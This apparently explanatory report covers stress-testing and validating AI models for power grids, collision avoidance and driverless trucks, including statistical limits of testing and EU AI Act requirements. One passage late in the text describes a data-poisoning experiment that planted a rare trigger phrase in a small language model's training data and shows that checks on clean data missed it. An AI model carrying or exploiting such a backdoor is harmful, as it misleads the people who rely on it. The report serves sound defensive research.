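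The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, here the disturbances, and learns from a score. Its score at each step is log *p(xₜ | sₜ)*, and at the end it gets a bonus if the system failed or a penalty based on how far the system was from failing. The logarithm turns the product of the probabilities into a sum, so the program can add up the score step by step.

Suppose two sequences make the utility's forecast fail. In the first, one important sensor breaks, with a probability of 0.001. In the second, three less important sensors fail in turn, each with a probability of 0.05, for a combined probability of 0.000125. The log probabilities add up to −6.9 for the first sequence and −9.0 for the second, so the program ranks the first higher. The penalty helps guide the search even before the program has found a failure. If the forecast can miss by up to 100 megawatts,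 a run that misses by 90 gets a penalty of 10, and a run that misses by 20 gets a penalty of 80. The program then tries more sequences like the one that led to the 90-megawatt miss.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The program controlled how the simulated pilots flew, except for their response to ACAS X's instructions.

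The stress test found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with equal computing time found none. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble, so these are not failure rates for real flights.

Most of the near-collisions had more than one cause. In one, two aircraft were turning towards each other, and one crossed the other's altitude during the five seconds its pilot took to respond. In some encounters between three aircraft, the system told all three to climb at the same rate. It coordinated aircraft in pairs, and the messages within each pair conflicted. The developers already knew about this problem, but the search found it without anyone describing it in advance.

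Lee and colleagues also adapted the method to compare two systems, by rewarding scenarios in which one fails and the other does not. They searched 27,000 paths in each direction and found 28 in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only the older system, TCAS, failed. A utility could run the same comparison before replacing a forecasting model, since a new model that is better on average may still fail on nights that the old one handled.

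Adaptive stress testing needs a probability for every disturbance. Engineers can estimate the probability of ice from weather records and of broken sensors from maintenance records, but nobody can estimate the probability of an intruder's decisions. The engineers could instead assume a particular effect of the attack, such as half the substation readings being false, and search for the most likely weather and equipment faults that would make it harmful.

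### Importance sampling

Engineers cannot tell from a likely path to failure how often the system fails overall. They could simulate random nights and count the failures, but this is very slow when failures are rare. The count's relative error is typically about 1/√(*nθ*), where *n* is the number of runs and *θ* is the probability of failure (*Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, 2026).

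Importance sampling makes rare conditions common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the standard estimator:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ 1(Xᵢ ∈ A) · p(Xᵢ) / q(Xᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, N

The *N* scenarios *Xᵢ* come from an artificial distribution *q* instead of the real one, *p*. The term 1(*Xᵢ* ∈ *A*) is 1 if the scenario ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The weight *p*/*q* makes a failure count for less if the simulation produces its conditions more often than they occur in reality.

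Suppose severe ice occurs on one night in 100 and a major sensor failure on one in 200, independently of each other. Both then occur on one night in 20,000. If the forecast fails on 40% of those nights and never otherwise, its true failure rate is 1 in 50,000. Engineers who don't know this rate and simulate 10,000 random nights have an 82% chance of seeing no failure.

They now simulate 1,000 nights in which each condition has a 50% chance. About 250 nights have both, and about 100 of those end in failure. The weight of each failure is the real probability of the combination divided by its probability in the simulation:

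p/q = (0.01 × 0.005) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0002

The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002, which is correct. Its typical error is about 9.5%. Direct sampling would need more than 5 million nights to be as accurate.

The engineers can also reuse the results if they change their estimate of *p*. If an attacker who waits for ice makes the combination 20 times as likely, the weight rises to 0.004 and the estimated failure rate to 0.0004, with no new simulations. The engineers still don't know which figure is right, but the runs show that the forecast fails on about 40% of nights when both happen, regardless of the attacker's timing.

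A poor choice of *q* can give a precise but wrong answer. Suppose the forecast also fails on one ordinary night in 10,000, perhaps because of a software fault when the clocks change. That is about five times as common as the failure the engineers found. Only 250 of their simulated nights are ordinary, so they have a 97.5% chance of seeing none of these failures and underestimating the total rate about sixfold. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) similarly warns that making an estimate vary less from run to run does not necessarily make it less likely to have missed an important scenario.

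The same paper points out that grid engineers often can't tell in advance whether a given outage is more dangerous with strong wind, strong sun or high demand. They can find out by simulating a plain random batch, seeing which conditions came closest to failure, shifting *q* towards those, and repeating. *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (2026) does this for faults that overload other lines, adjusting how often it simulates each line's failure and how long the fault lasts. It then freezes *q* and estimates the probability from a fresh batch, because chance failures in the runs that shaped *q* could distort the estimate.

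### Searches compared with random testing

Until recently, researchers had mostly tried these searches on simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial driverless truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The study compared choosing these errors at random with adaptive stress testing and with diffusion-based sampling, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far.

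| Method | Test runs | Runs that ended in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | about 95% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | about 3% | $0.52 |

The table leaves out the 1,000 training runs that each search used first. Even with those included, adaptive stress testing took about 14 hours and diffusion-based sampling about 17, while the random runs took 26 hours and found no failures.

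The 95% measures how well the search had learned to cause collisions, so it is weak evidence of how safe the truck is. Most of those collisions followed a similar pattern. Diffusion-based sampling found far fewer collisions, but they were more varied and required errors that were much more likely to occur. Four of its nine collisions were physically unavoidable with the truck's brakes, so only the other five count as planner failures. An engineer with a limited budget might well learn more from those five than from hundreds of similar crashes.

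The truck's planner selects paths by a hierarchy of rules, so the experiment is not direct evidence about machine-learning models. However, the searches need only the software's inputs and outputs, so they can also be applied to such models. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method that predicts risky moments and concentrates tests around them. In trials on two driving systems built on neural networks, its tests produced failures at a rate 187% higher than random testing on one system but only 37% higher on the other, so the advantage of a search depends on the system being tested. Humeniuk and colleagues compared their method with another search instead of random testing, and found 60–70% more valid failures by also varying the cars' starting positions and speeds.

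The main obstacle to stress-testing a power grid is the number of possible combinations of outages. A grid with 200 lines has 19,900 pairs of lines and about 1.3 million groups of three. In *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026) trained a generative model to propose severe outages for the grid's current condition, then checked the proposals with full power-flow calculations. On four standard test grids of 14 to 118 buses, this method consistently found more severe cases than uniform random sampling with the same number of calculations.

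The search by Mai and colleagues may miss some severe outages. To collect training examples, they scored multi-line outages with a graph neural network trained only on intact grids and single outages, and such networks sometimes extrapolate poorly to heavier damage. If the network wrongly rates an outage as severe, the final calculations will catch the error, but an outage it wrongly rates as harmless may never reach them. The scenarios also contain only physical outages, so the search would not find a failure that requires false readings as well.

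### Real equipment and real people

In an ordinary simulation, the model runs on an office computer and its answers take effect immediately. Hardware-in-the-loop testing is more realistic because engineers connect the actual controller to a simulator that reproduces the grid in real time. The controller receives voltages and messages as it would in a substation, and its commands change the simulated grid.

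Such a test can expose failures unrelated to accuracy. For example, the best neural network in the Georgia Tech comparison was accurate but too slow for protective equipment. On a test bench, engineers would see the circuit breaker open too late and the damage spread. The test can also expose messages arriving out of order, or a controller restarting after a dip in its own power supply.

The drawback of testing on real equipment is that scenarios run in real time, so one bench can run at most 144 ten-minute scenarios a day. It makes sense to search for failures in a fast simulator first and replay only the worst ones on real equipment.

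Drills also test how people respond in a crisis. Avraam and colleagues describe two three-day exercises that the US National Guard designed and ran, one with the City of Houston in 2018 and one with the State of Indiana in 2021. Both simulated a cyberattack during extreme weather. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation has held a larger exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011, in which utilities practise their response to cyber and physical attacks on the grid.

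These drills test organisations, and would include a forecasting model only if the planners added one. The planners could give the model the scenario's data, including the false readings, and show its predictions to the dispatchers. They would learn how long the dispatchers take to distrust a bad forecast and whether anyone knows who may switch the model off. A three-day drill covers only one scenario, or a few at most, and everybody knows that something is about to go wrong. A drill is therefore a poor way to estimate how often a failure happens, but it works well for finding practical problems, such as an emergency phone list stored on the server that the attack has disabled.

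### What the simulator leaves out

No search can find a failure that depends on a link missing from the simulator. For example, the simulator's designers might not know that a power cut would stop the pumps that cool a telephone exchange, cutting dispatchers off from their repair crews. US Energy Department officials say AI is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). That could reveal some missing links, but the resulting model will also have gaps.

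Leaving things out of a simulation can also make a system look worse than it is. ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic well before it tells them to climb or descend. The simulator Lee and colleagues used left out the effect of those early warnings, so some of the sudden manoeuvres in their near-collisions would be even rarer in practice than calculated. Warner and colleagues have not yet explored how closely their simulated collisions match the behaviour of a real truck. They drew the position errors from a distribution meant as an upper limit on what the truck's sensors are allowed to produce, so a sensor that meets this requirement should do no worse.

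For these reasons, a failure in a simulator is best treated as a lead to investigate. Engineers can replay it on real equipment, look for similar near misses in the records, or ask a dispatcher whether it could happen.

### Conditions that nobody lists

Designers of stress tests can include only what they think of. In research on driverless cars, they usually choose a scenario's features themselves without drawing directly on crash records, according to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026).

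A search can find unexpected failures by combining ordinary conditions, but it can't find a condition that is missing from its list. Lee and colleagues gave their program only ordinary aircraft movements, and it combined them into the three-way conflict. But if a utility's list doesn't include a wind farm that runs normally while sending no readings, the search won't test for it. The 2025 attacks on Polish wind farms caused this condition, so a utility that reads other companies' incident reports could add it to the list.

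A utility can also roughly estimate how many conditions it has missed by having two teams write lists separately. Suppose the first team lists 40 conditions and the second lists 30, with 24 in common. The second team thought of 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also thought of 60% of all relevant conditions, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. Two teams of electrical engineers will probably overlook the same things, which makes the estimate too low. A second team of dispatchers or telephone engineers would be a better check.

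### Repairing only the cases found

After a test, the obvious repair is to add the failed scenarios to the training data. If the retrained model then passes those scenarios, that shows only that it has learned those cases. Suppose the utility retrains its forecasting model on 60 failures and it then passes all 60. It fails 6 of 60 new scenarios from the same generator, and 30 of 60 in which a sudden thaw follows the ice, a sequence the generator never produced.

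The truck experiment shows that a weakness can extend beyond the scenario in which it was found. Warner and colleagues shifted the other vehicle's cut-in point by five metres in either direction and reused the errors that their program had learned to produce. All 200 runs ended in a collision. A repair tailored to the original distance might leave most of this weakness in place. The researchers plan to train their searches on more varied scenarios, because a search, like a model, can overfit to one situation.

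A retest is more informative if it changes more than the random numbers used in the first test. The engineers could use another search method, withhold a type of event from the repair, or ask a colleague who has not seen the failures to write new scenarios. Once they change the model in response to a set of scenarios, that set is in effect training data, so they should hold some scenarios back until the repairs are finished.

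## Why is routine validation not enough?

Routine validation can show that a model is bad, but a good result is only weak evidence that the model will work in a crisis. Rare failures barely change a model's average score, a handful of recorded crises is too few to show that failures are rare, and two models with identical test results can behave differently once conditions change.

### Averages hide rare failures

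Suppose 0.1% of the invented utility's test cases come from crises. A forecasting model is right, meaning within 100 megawatts, in 98% of ordinary cases and 20% of crises. Its average accuracy is:

0.999 × 98% + 0.001 × 20% = 97.92%

If the model were right in every crisis, it would score 98.00%. Getting four out of five crises wrong lowers that score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The utility may even buy the worse model. The table compares this model with a steadier competitor, assuming a wrong forecast costs $1,000 in ordinary conditions and $1 million in a crisis.

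| Model | Right in ordinary cases | Right in crises | Average accuracy | Expected cost per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle | 98% | 20% | 97.92% | $820 |
| Steadier | 97.9% | 90% | 97.89% | $121 |

The brittle model has the higher average but costs almost seven times as much. In a test of 10,000 cases, their 0.03-point gap is far smaller than the sampling error of about 0.14 points, so which model scored higher would depend largely on chance.

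Scoring crises separately solves this problem, and it takes only a few crises. Those 10,000 cases include about ten. A model that is right in only 20% of crises has less than one chance in 1,000 of getting seven or more of the ten right. Ten crises can therefore be enough to identify a very poor model, but they are far too few to show that a model is very good.

### How many crises a test needs

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of crises and each crisis is an independent trial. The chance that it gets through *n* crises without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers who see no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of *p* that would have given such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The limit is where the chance equals 5%:

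(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. The utility has about two days of severe ice a year, so if each counts as one crisis, real weather would supply the evidence very slowly:

| Failure rate to rule out | Crises needed, with no failure | Years of ice days |
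|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 15 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,500 |

If the model fails once, the last requirement rises from about 3,000 crises to about 4,700. The test would also reject many good models. A model that fails in 1 crisis in 2,000 has half the failure rate the utility allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 crises without a failure.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

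That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate a fatality rate of that size to within 20%, researchers would have to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

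When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles in six years. Driverless fleets have grown enormously since, and 275 million miles is no longer out of reach. But most of those miles are ordinary. If one mile in 100,000 is driven in a crisis, such as a flood that has also put the traffic lights out, 275 million miles include only 2,750 crisis miles. Even if no failures occurred in those crisis miles, that record would only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 900 crisis miles.

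Engineers faced this problem with conventional software decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, considers aircraft software that must fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion, or once every 10 billion hours on average. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of over a million years for the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

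No utility needs a forecast that reliable, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty a utility faces. Researchers also disagree about how general the conclusion is. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that one can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

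### Simulated crises and prior evidence

Simulation removes the shortage of trials. Butler and Finelli calculated that the wait is much shorter for software that acts rarely but runs quickly on a test computer. If the software receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls from a million years to 1.3 years. The utility's day-ahead forecast is software of this kind. If simulating one night takes a minute, 3,000 nights take about two days.

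The rule of three then limits the failure rate in simulated crises, not in real ones. Suppose the simulator never produces a share *u* of the crises that actually happen. In the worst case the model fails in all of them, so the limit becomes:

p ≤ (1 − u) × 3/n + u

If *u* is one in 20, 3,000 simulated nights without a failure give an upper limit of 5.1% instead of 0.1%. A million more would not bring it below 5%. Engineers would learn far more by finding out what the simulator lacks.

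Evidence of safety comes from precautions taken during development as well as from tests. A researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, that nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions. The useful question is how much safe driving adds to the confidence that those precautions justify.

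How confident engineers should be in a model after a clean validation record depends heavily on how likely they thought a flaw was beforehand. Suppose a forecasting model either works in every crisis or has a hidden flaw that makes it fail in one crisis in 20. If it gets through 20 crises without a failure, that is only mild evidence against a flaw, because a flawed model would do so 36% of the time. Engineers who initially thought a flaw was 10% likely should now think it 4% likely, while those who started at 50% should still think it 26% likely. A regulator and a vendor with different initial estimates could therefore see the same record and reasonably disagree about whether the model is safe.

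### Dependent trials and changing models

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and data from crises rarely meet that assumption. Suppose the engineers test the forecast on 3,000 hours of severe ice, from 60 storms of 50 hours each, and find no failures. The hours within a storm share the same broken lines and failed sensors. If the model always succeeds or fails for a whole storm at a time, there are only 60 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 5%, not 0.1%.

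Real dependence is usually partial. Survey statisticians use a rough correction:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of cases in each group, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two cases in the same group. With 50 hours per storm and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 hours are equivalent to about 278 independent hours, which gives a limit of about 1.1%. The engineers would have to guess the correlation, because a record without failures does not show how failures cluster.

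An intruder who knows which conditions the model handles badly will choose them, so a low failure rate in random trials does not limit the failure rate under attack.

Updates also limit the evidence, which applies only to the version that engineers tested. If the utility retrains its forecast every summer, each version is used on only about two ice days before it is replaced. With so few days, the exact formula, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is more accurate than the approximation. Two ice days without a failure rule out only failure rates above 78%.

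Even if engineers carry the evidence forward by tracking how quickly repairs improve a program, testing can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data on a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the rate about fourfold. At that pace, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The trend also might not continue. Retraining a neural network is more likely to break such a trend than repairing one line of a program, since it can change every parameter at once. The researcher on the mailing list says later work can allow for a change in the car or its use, but that strong claims remain hard to prove.

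The utility could demand less of the model and rely on a backup. If dispatchers corrected 99% of bad forecasts, a model that failed in one crisis in ten would cause harm in only one in 1,000, and 29 crises without a failure would be enough to test the model. Saman Zonouz, a security researcher quoted in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), similarly wants a grid that keeps operating safely even if an AI system fails.

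The utility would also have to test its backup, the dispatchers. By the same rule, it would have to watch them correct about 300 bad forecasts in a row to show that they catch 99%. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the dispatchers' errors are unrelated to the model's, but a false substation reading could mislead both. Butler and Finelli object to the same assumption about separately written programs that check each other, because nobody can confirm it by experiment at very high levels of reliability.

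### Identical results from different models

Even an enormous test leaves a gap, because two models can give exactly the same answers in every test and different ones in a crisis. Shakhovska and colleagues prove this in what they call the separation theorem. Let *P* be the conditions of the test and *P′* the conditions in which people use the model. For any loss of accuracy *γ* below one half, one can construct *P*, *P′* and two models with these properties:

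- Under *P*, the models give identical predictions, so they have the same accuracy, the same confidence and the same coverage.
- Under *P′*, the second model's accuracy is lower by at least *γ*.
- The second model gives weight to an input that the first ignores. The difference in how the two models use their inputs can be almost as large as the measure allows.

The proof needs only an input *v* that is zero in every test case. If *s(x)* is the first model's score for a case, the second model's score is:

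s′(x) = s(x) + W × v

When *v* is zero, the two scores are equal whatever the weight *W*. Suppose that in the invented utility's fault detector, *v* is 1 if a substation is running on its emergency battery, and that no substation did so in ten years of records. During the ice storm, the other inputs give a damaged sensor a score of −2 for "healthy", which the detector converts into a probability of 12%. If the battery has switched on and *W* is 8, the score becomes 6 and the probability 99.8%, so the detector wrongly classifies the sensor as healthy with high confidence. No test on held-out records could have revealed the weight, because *v* is zero in all of them.

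Shakhovska and colleagues checked the construction on artificial data with 12 inputs, five of them informative. They fitted a simple classifier, added a column of zeros to the data, and made a copy of the classifier with a weight of 8 on that column. The two versions agreed exactly on the test data. When the column contained nonzero values, the original was right 82% of the time and the copy 41%, worse than random guessing.

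Therefore, no check based only on these test results can tell the two models apart. Any rule that rejects the bad one will reject the good one equally often. More test cases from the same conditions would not help, so this problem is different from the shortage of crises.

### How far the proof applies to real models

The researchers put the harmful weight there by hand, and they say the example shows that such a pair can exist, not that deployed models usually contain one. In a sense, the theorem formalises what testers have always known, that results on tested inputs prove nothing about untested ones. How much the theorem matters depends on whether such weights arise in practice.

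Ordinary training does not create them, but it may fail to remove them. A training program adjusts each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, and for the weight on *v* that slope is:

∂ℓ/∂W = (∂ℓ/∂s) × v

If *v* is always zero, the slope is also zero and the weight keeps its starting value. A simple classifier whose weight starts at zero therefore correctly ignores the input. A neural network starts with random weights, so it keeps a random response to the input unless engineers add a penalty that shrinks unused weights. This response is normally small, far below 8, but it varies with the random seed and so contributes to underspecification.

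In a second theorem, Shakhovska and colleagues let the input *v* vary slightly in the test data instead of keeping it completely inactive. The two models' coverage differed by less than half a percentage point as long as the standard deviation of *v* was 0.1 or less, and the gap in accuracy grew only in proportion to that standard deviation. Engineers could easily mistake differences this small for noise.

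Compound disruptions make the theorem more relevant, because a combination of inputs can be inactive even if each input varies. Suppose the fault detector's score includes the term *W* × ice × missing readings, where ice and missing readings are each 1 if present and 0 if not. If the records include icy days and days with missing readings, but never both at once, the term is zero in every record and in every test that applies one condition at a time. Changing *W* from 0 to 8 would not affect any of those results, but it would change the score when both conditions occur together. With 50 on/off inputs there are 1,225 pairs, and many will never have been recorded together. Networks do learn such combined effects, so this seems a more realistic danger than a single input that never varies in the records.

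An attacker can also create a large weight deliberately by tampering with training data. Shakhovska and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight language model, to predict which Telegram messages people forward most. They altered some of the training messages in one class so that a rare phrase became a signal for heavy forwarding. When they altered a fifth of that class, the model misclassified 99% of other messages containing the phrase, compared with 39% when they altered none. Its coverage on clean messages stayed between 88% and 90% in every setting. The researchers ran each setting only once, but the effect is large.

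Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that engineers must examine how a model uses its inputs as well as what it predicts. Their reasoning holds for their constructed pair, but the language-model experiment shows that such an examination may find little. Their check on which words the model relied on also used clean messages, so the phrase never appeared and the check could not detect the tampering.

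A utility that buys forecasts through a vendor's online service sees only the predictions, so it would need the vendor or an independent auditor to examine the model's weights. It can still run a stress test that switches on the inactive input, because the theorem covers only tests in which that input stays off. Engineers can start with a quick search of the training data for inputs that never change and pairs that never occur together, then remove them from the model or include them in the next stress test.

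### What validation can still do

Routine validation is still useful. A forecasting model that misses by 15% on a mild Tuesday is unlikely to do well in an ice storm, and a held-out test will reveal that error with little effort. There is also good evidence that models that score better on familiar data usually score better on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared a wide range of image models under several natural shifts, including new photographs, satellite images from other times and places, and wildlife pictures from new cameras. In most cases, a model's accuracy on familiar images closely predicted its accuracy on the shifted ones. This relation held across different architectures, training-set sizes and lengths of training.

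Such a correlation can help predict which model will do better in a crisis, but not whether any of them will do well enough to use. Three models that score 90%, 94% and 98% in ordinary conditions might score 10%, 15% and 20% in a crisis. The ordinary scores would predict the ranking perfectly, but all three models would be too inaccurate for the utility to use.

Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations for some artificial image distortions and for tissue slides from a new hospital. In later work, Sanyal and colleagues found that noisy data can reverse the correlation, and Dogoulis and colleagues found that the best network on an intact grid was among the worst after the grid lost a line.

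The correlation is probably least useful when a utility is choosing which model to buy. Accuracy on familiar data separates strong models from weak ones across a wide range of quality. But a utility's shortlist contains only good models with nearly equal scores, and the small differences may reflect little more than the random seed, as in the speech-recognition experiment by Ginjala and colleagues. A sensible buyer would use routine validation to draw up the shortlist and stress tests to choose from it.

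### What current rules require

None of the main rules and standards explicitly requires a test of combined disruptions. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a binding requirement. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

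The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the Act's robustness provisions, which require high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their lifecycle. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and resilient to outsiders who try to change their behaviour. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

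Providers must also declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to report accuracy in rare conditions separately. A provider could perhaps declare only the 97.92% figure. Article 9 of the Act offers more protection. It requires providers to test a high-risk system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance and suited to its intended purpose. For a system meant to work in storms, a regulator could reasonably expect a separate threshold for storms.

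A requirement for a combined test is harder to derive from Article 15, which deals with faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. A provider could show resilience to each without simulating an attack during a fault. An amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), may widen this gap. It treats products that meet certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate cybersecurity law, as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so different teams could test for faults and attacks under different laws. However, the AI Act's risk-management duties cover reasonably foreseeable risks, and since the attacks on Polish energy sites during snowstorms in December 2025, a provider would struggle to argue that an attack during a fault is unforeseeable.

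Specialists have also found the wording difficult. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15*, includes reports of robustness tests "under difficult or imperfect conditions", but this is one institute's interpretation and has no legal force.

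The *Digital Omnibus*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Utilities and regulators may well disagree about whether yearly retraining counts as a significant change.

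It is also unclear which of a utility's models the Act covers. Under the European Union's amended definition, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure endangers them. Systems used only to improve performance or efficiency do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A demand forecast mostly saves money by keeping fewer power stations running, but an error in it during an ice storm could leave homes without heating. A lawyer could therefore argue that the forecast is a safety component or that it is not.

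Engineers still lack most of the technical standards that would define "appropriate" in numbers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. They published one standard for high-risk systems in October 2026, on quality management, and are still developing the others. Those standards might include combined tests, but they may not set a numerical reliability target. According to Ashmore, standards are unlikely to make measuring software reliability an explicit objective, because engineers cannot measure it in every case. A company that only follows the standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk where it could have measured reliability.

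In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and their partners issued guidance on AI in operational technology that is closer to the utility's situation. They advise owners to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems and to test AI thoroughly before relying on it in live operations. The guidance is not binding, however, so an owner who never tests its AI against a storm and an attack together breaks no rule.

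Driverless cars fall largely outside Article 15 because the AI Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate legislation. The main technical standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken is ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality. For example, a camera may work correctly but miss a pedestrian because of low sun on a wet road. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then make the known hazardous ones safer and search for unknown hazardous ones. That search can include several kinds of bad weather and difficult traffic at once.

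ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers, and equipment faults that fall under ISO 26262. A snowstorm in which one sensor fails while an intruder falsifies another's data would involve all three standards. A manufacturer could follow each standard carefully and still never test that combination.

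## Which training methods make models less brittle?

Every method for making a model less brittle relies on an assumption about the coming crisis and helps most when that assumption holds. Training on randomly altered copies of the data did best in the largest comparison, which used images. No method helped in every case on faulty sensor data.

| Method | What it assumes about the crisis |
|---|---|
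| Altered or simulated training data | Engineers can generate something like it in advance |
| Training for the worst-performing group | It is a known kind of event that becomes more common |
| Built-in physical laws | The laws still hold and the inputs are true |
| Updating during the event | New data arrive quickly and are true |
| Broad pretraining | Something similar appears in the pretraining data |

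### Altered data and simulated emergencies

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training records. The invented utility's engineers could copy an ordinary January evening, blank out a third of the substation readings and keep the recorded demand as the right answer, since missing readings don't change how much electricity people use. If they cut off a fifth of the homes in the copy, they also have to lower the demand, using a simulator or at least a rule to calculate the new figure. The model can then learn from an emergency that never happened, but it will also learn the simulator's mistakes.

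Random alterations may miss the ones that a model handles worst. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, search for those during training. Their objective is:

minimise over w: E[ max ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w) over δ in Δ ]

Here *w* is the network's adjustable numbers, *x* is an image and *y* is its correct label. *G* is a program that changes the image, for example by adding snow. The setting *δ* controls the change, and *Δ* is the range of settings allowed. The inner step finds the change that most increases the network's error, and the outer step adjusts *w* to reduce that error.

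For changes with no simple formula, such as weather, Robey and colleagues trained a second network to act as *G*, using unlabelled images. Their method was up to 30 percentage points more accurate on distorted photographs than the alternatives. It also helped when two changes occurred at once, and a *G* learned from one collection of images could help on another. However, the engineers had to know which kind of change to prepare for.

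### A ranking of 26 methods

When Jeon and colleagues compared 26 methods under single and combined shifts, simple augmentation did best overall, beating most of the more elaborate methods, including those designed for a particular shift. The table gives average accuracy for each family of methods. The researchers created the shifts in the constructed datasets, while the natural datasets are the wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue scans. The pretrained networks were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

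| Family of methods | Constructed, from scratch | Constructed, pretrained | Natural, from scratch | Natural, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ResNet18) | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Simple augmentation | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Removing spurious correlations | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| Generalising from a single source | 63.2% | 80.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |
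| Training for the worst group | 61.6% | 78.5% | 44.3% | 63.3% |
| General out-of-distribution methods | 60.5% | 81.0% | 47.6% | 63.9% |

For models trained from scratch, augmentation added 7 points on the constructed data but lost almost 3 on the natural data, though that loss is about as large as the stated uncertainty. For pretrained models, augmentation improved results on both. Pretraining itself helped more than any of these families of methods, adding 19 points to ordinary training on the constructed data and 8 on the natural data.

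Methods that helped with one shift tended to help with the others, even if they were designed for only one. Augmentation also raised accuracy when there was no shift. This suggests that part of its benefit came from helping models learn from small training sets, some of which had fewer than 100 images. A utility with ten years of hourly records might therefore gain less from augmentation.

### Faults absent from the training

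Results on sensor data are less encouraging. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods on forecasts of air quality, wind power, transformer readings and motorway traffic. They added eight kinds of fault to the input history, such as noise, drift, frozen sensors and missing readings. The augmented models were trained on seven related kinds of fault but on none of the eight in the test, so the results measure how well the method protects against faults it wasn't designed for.

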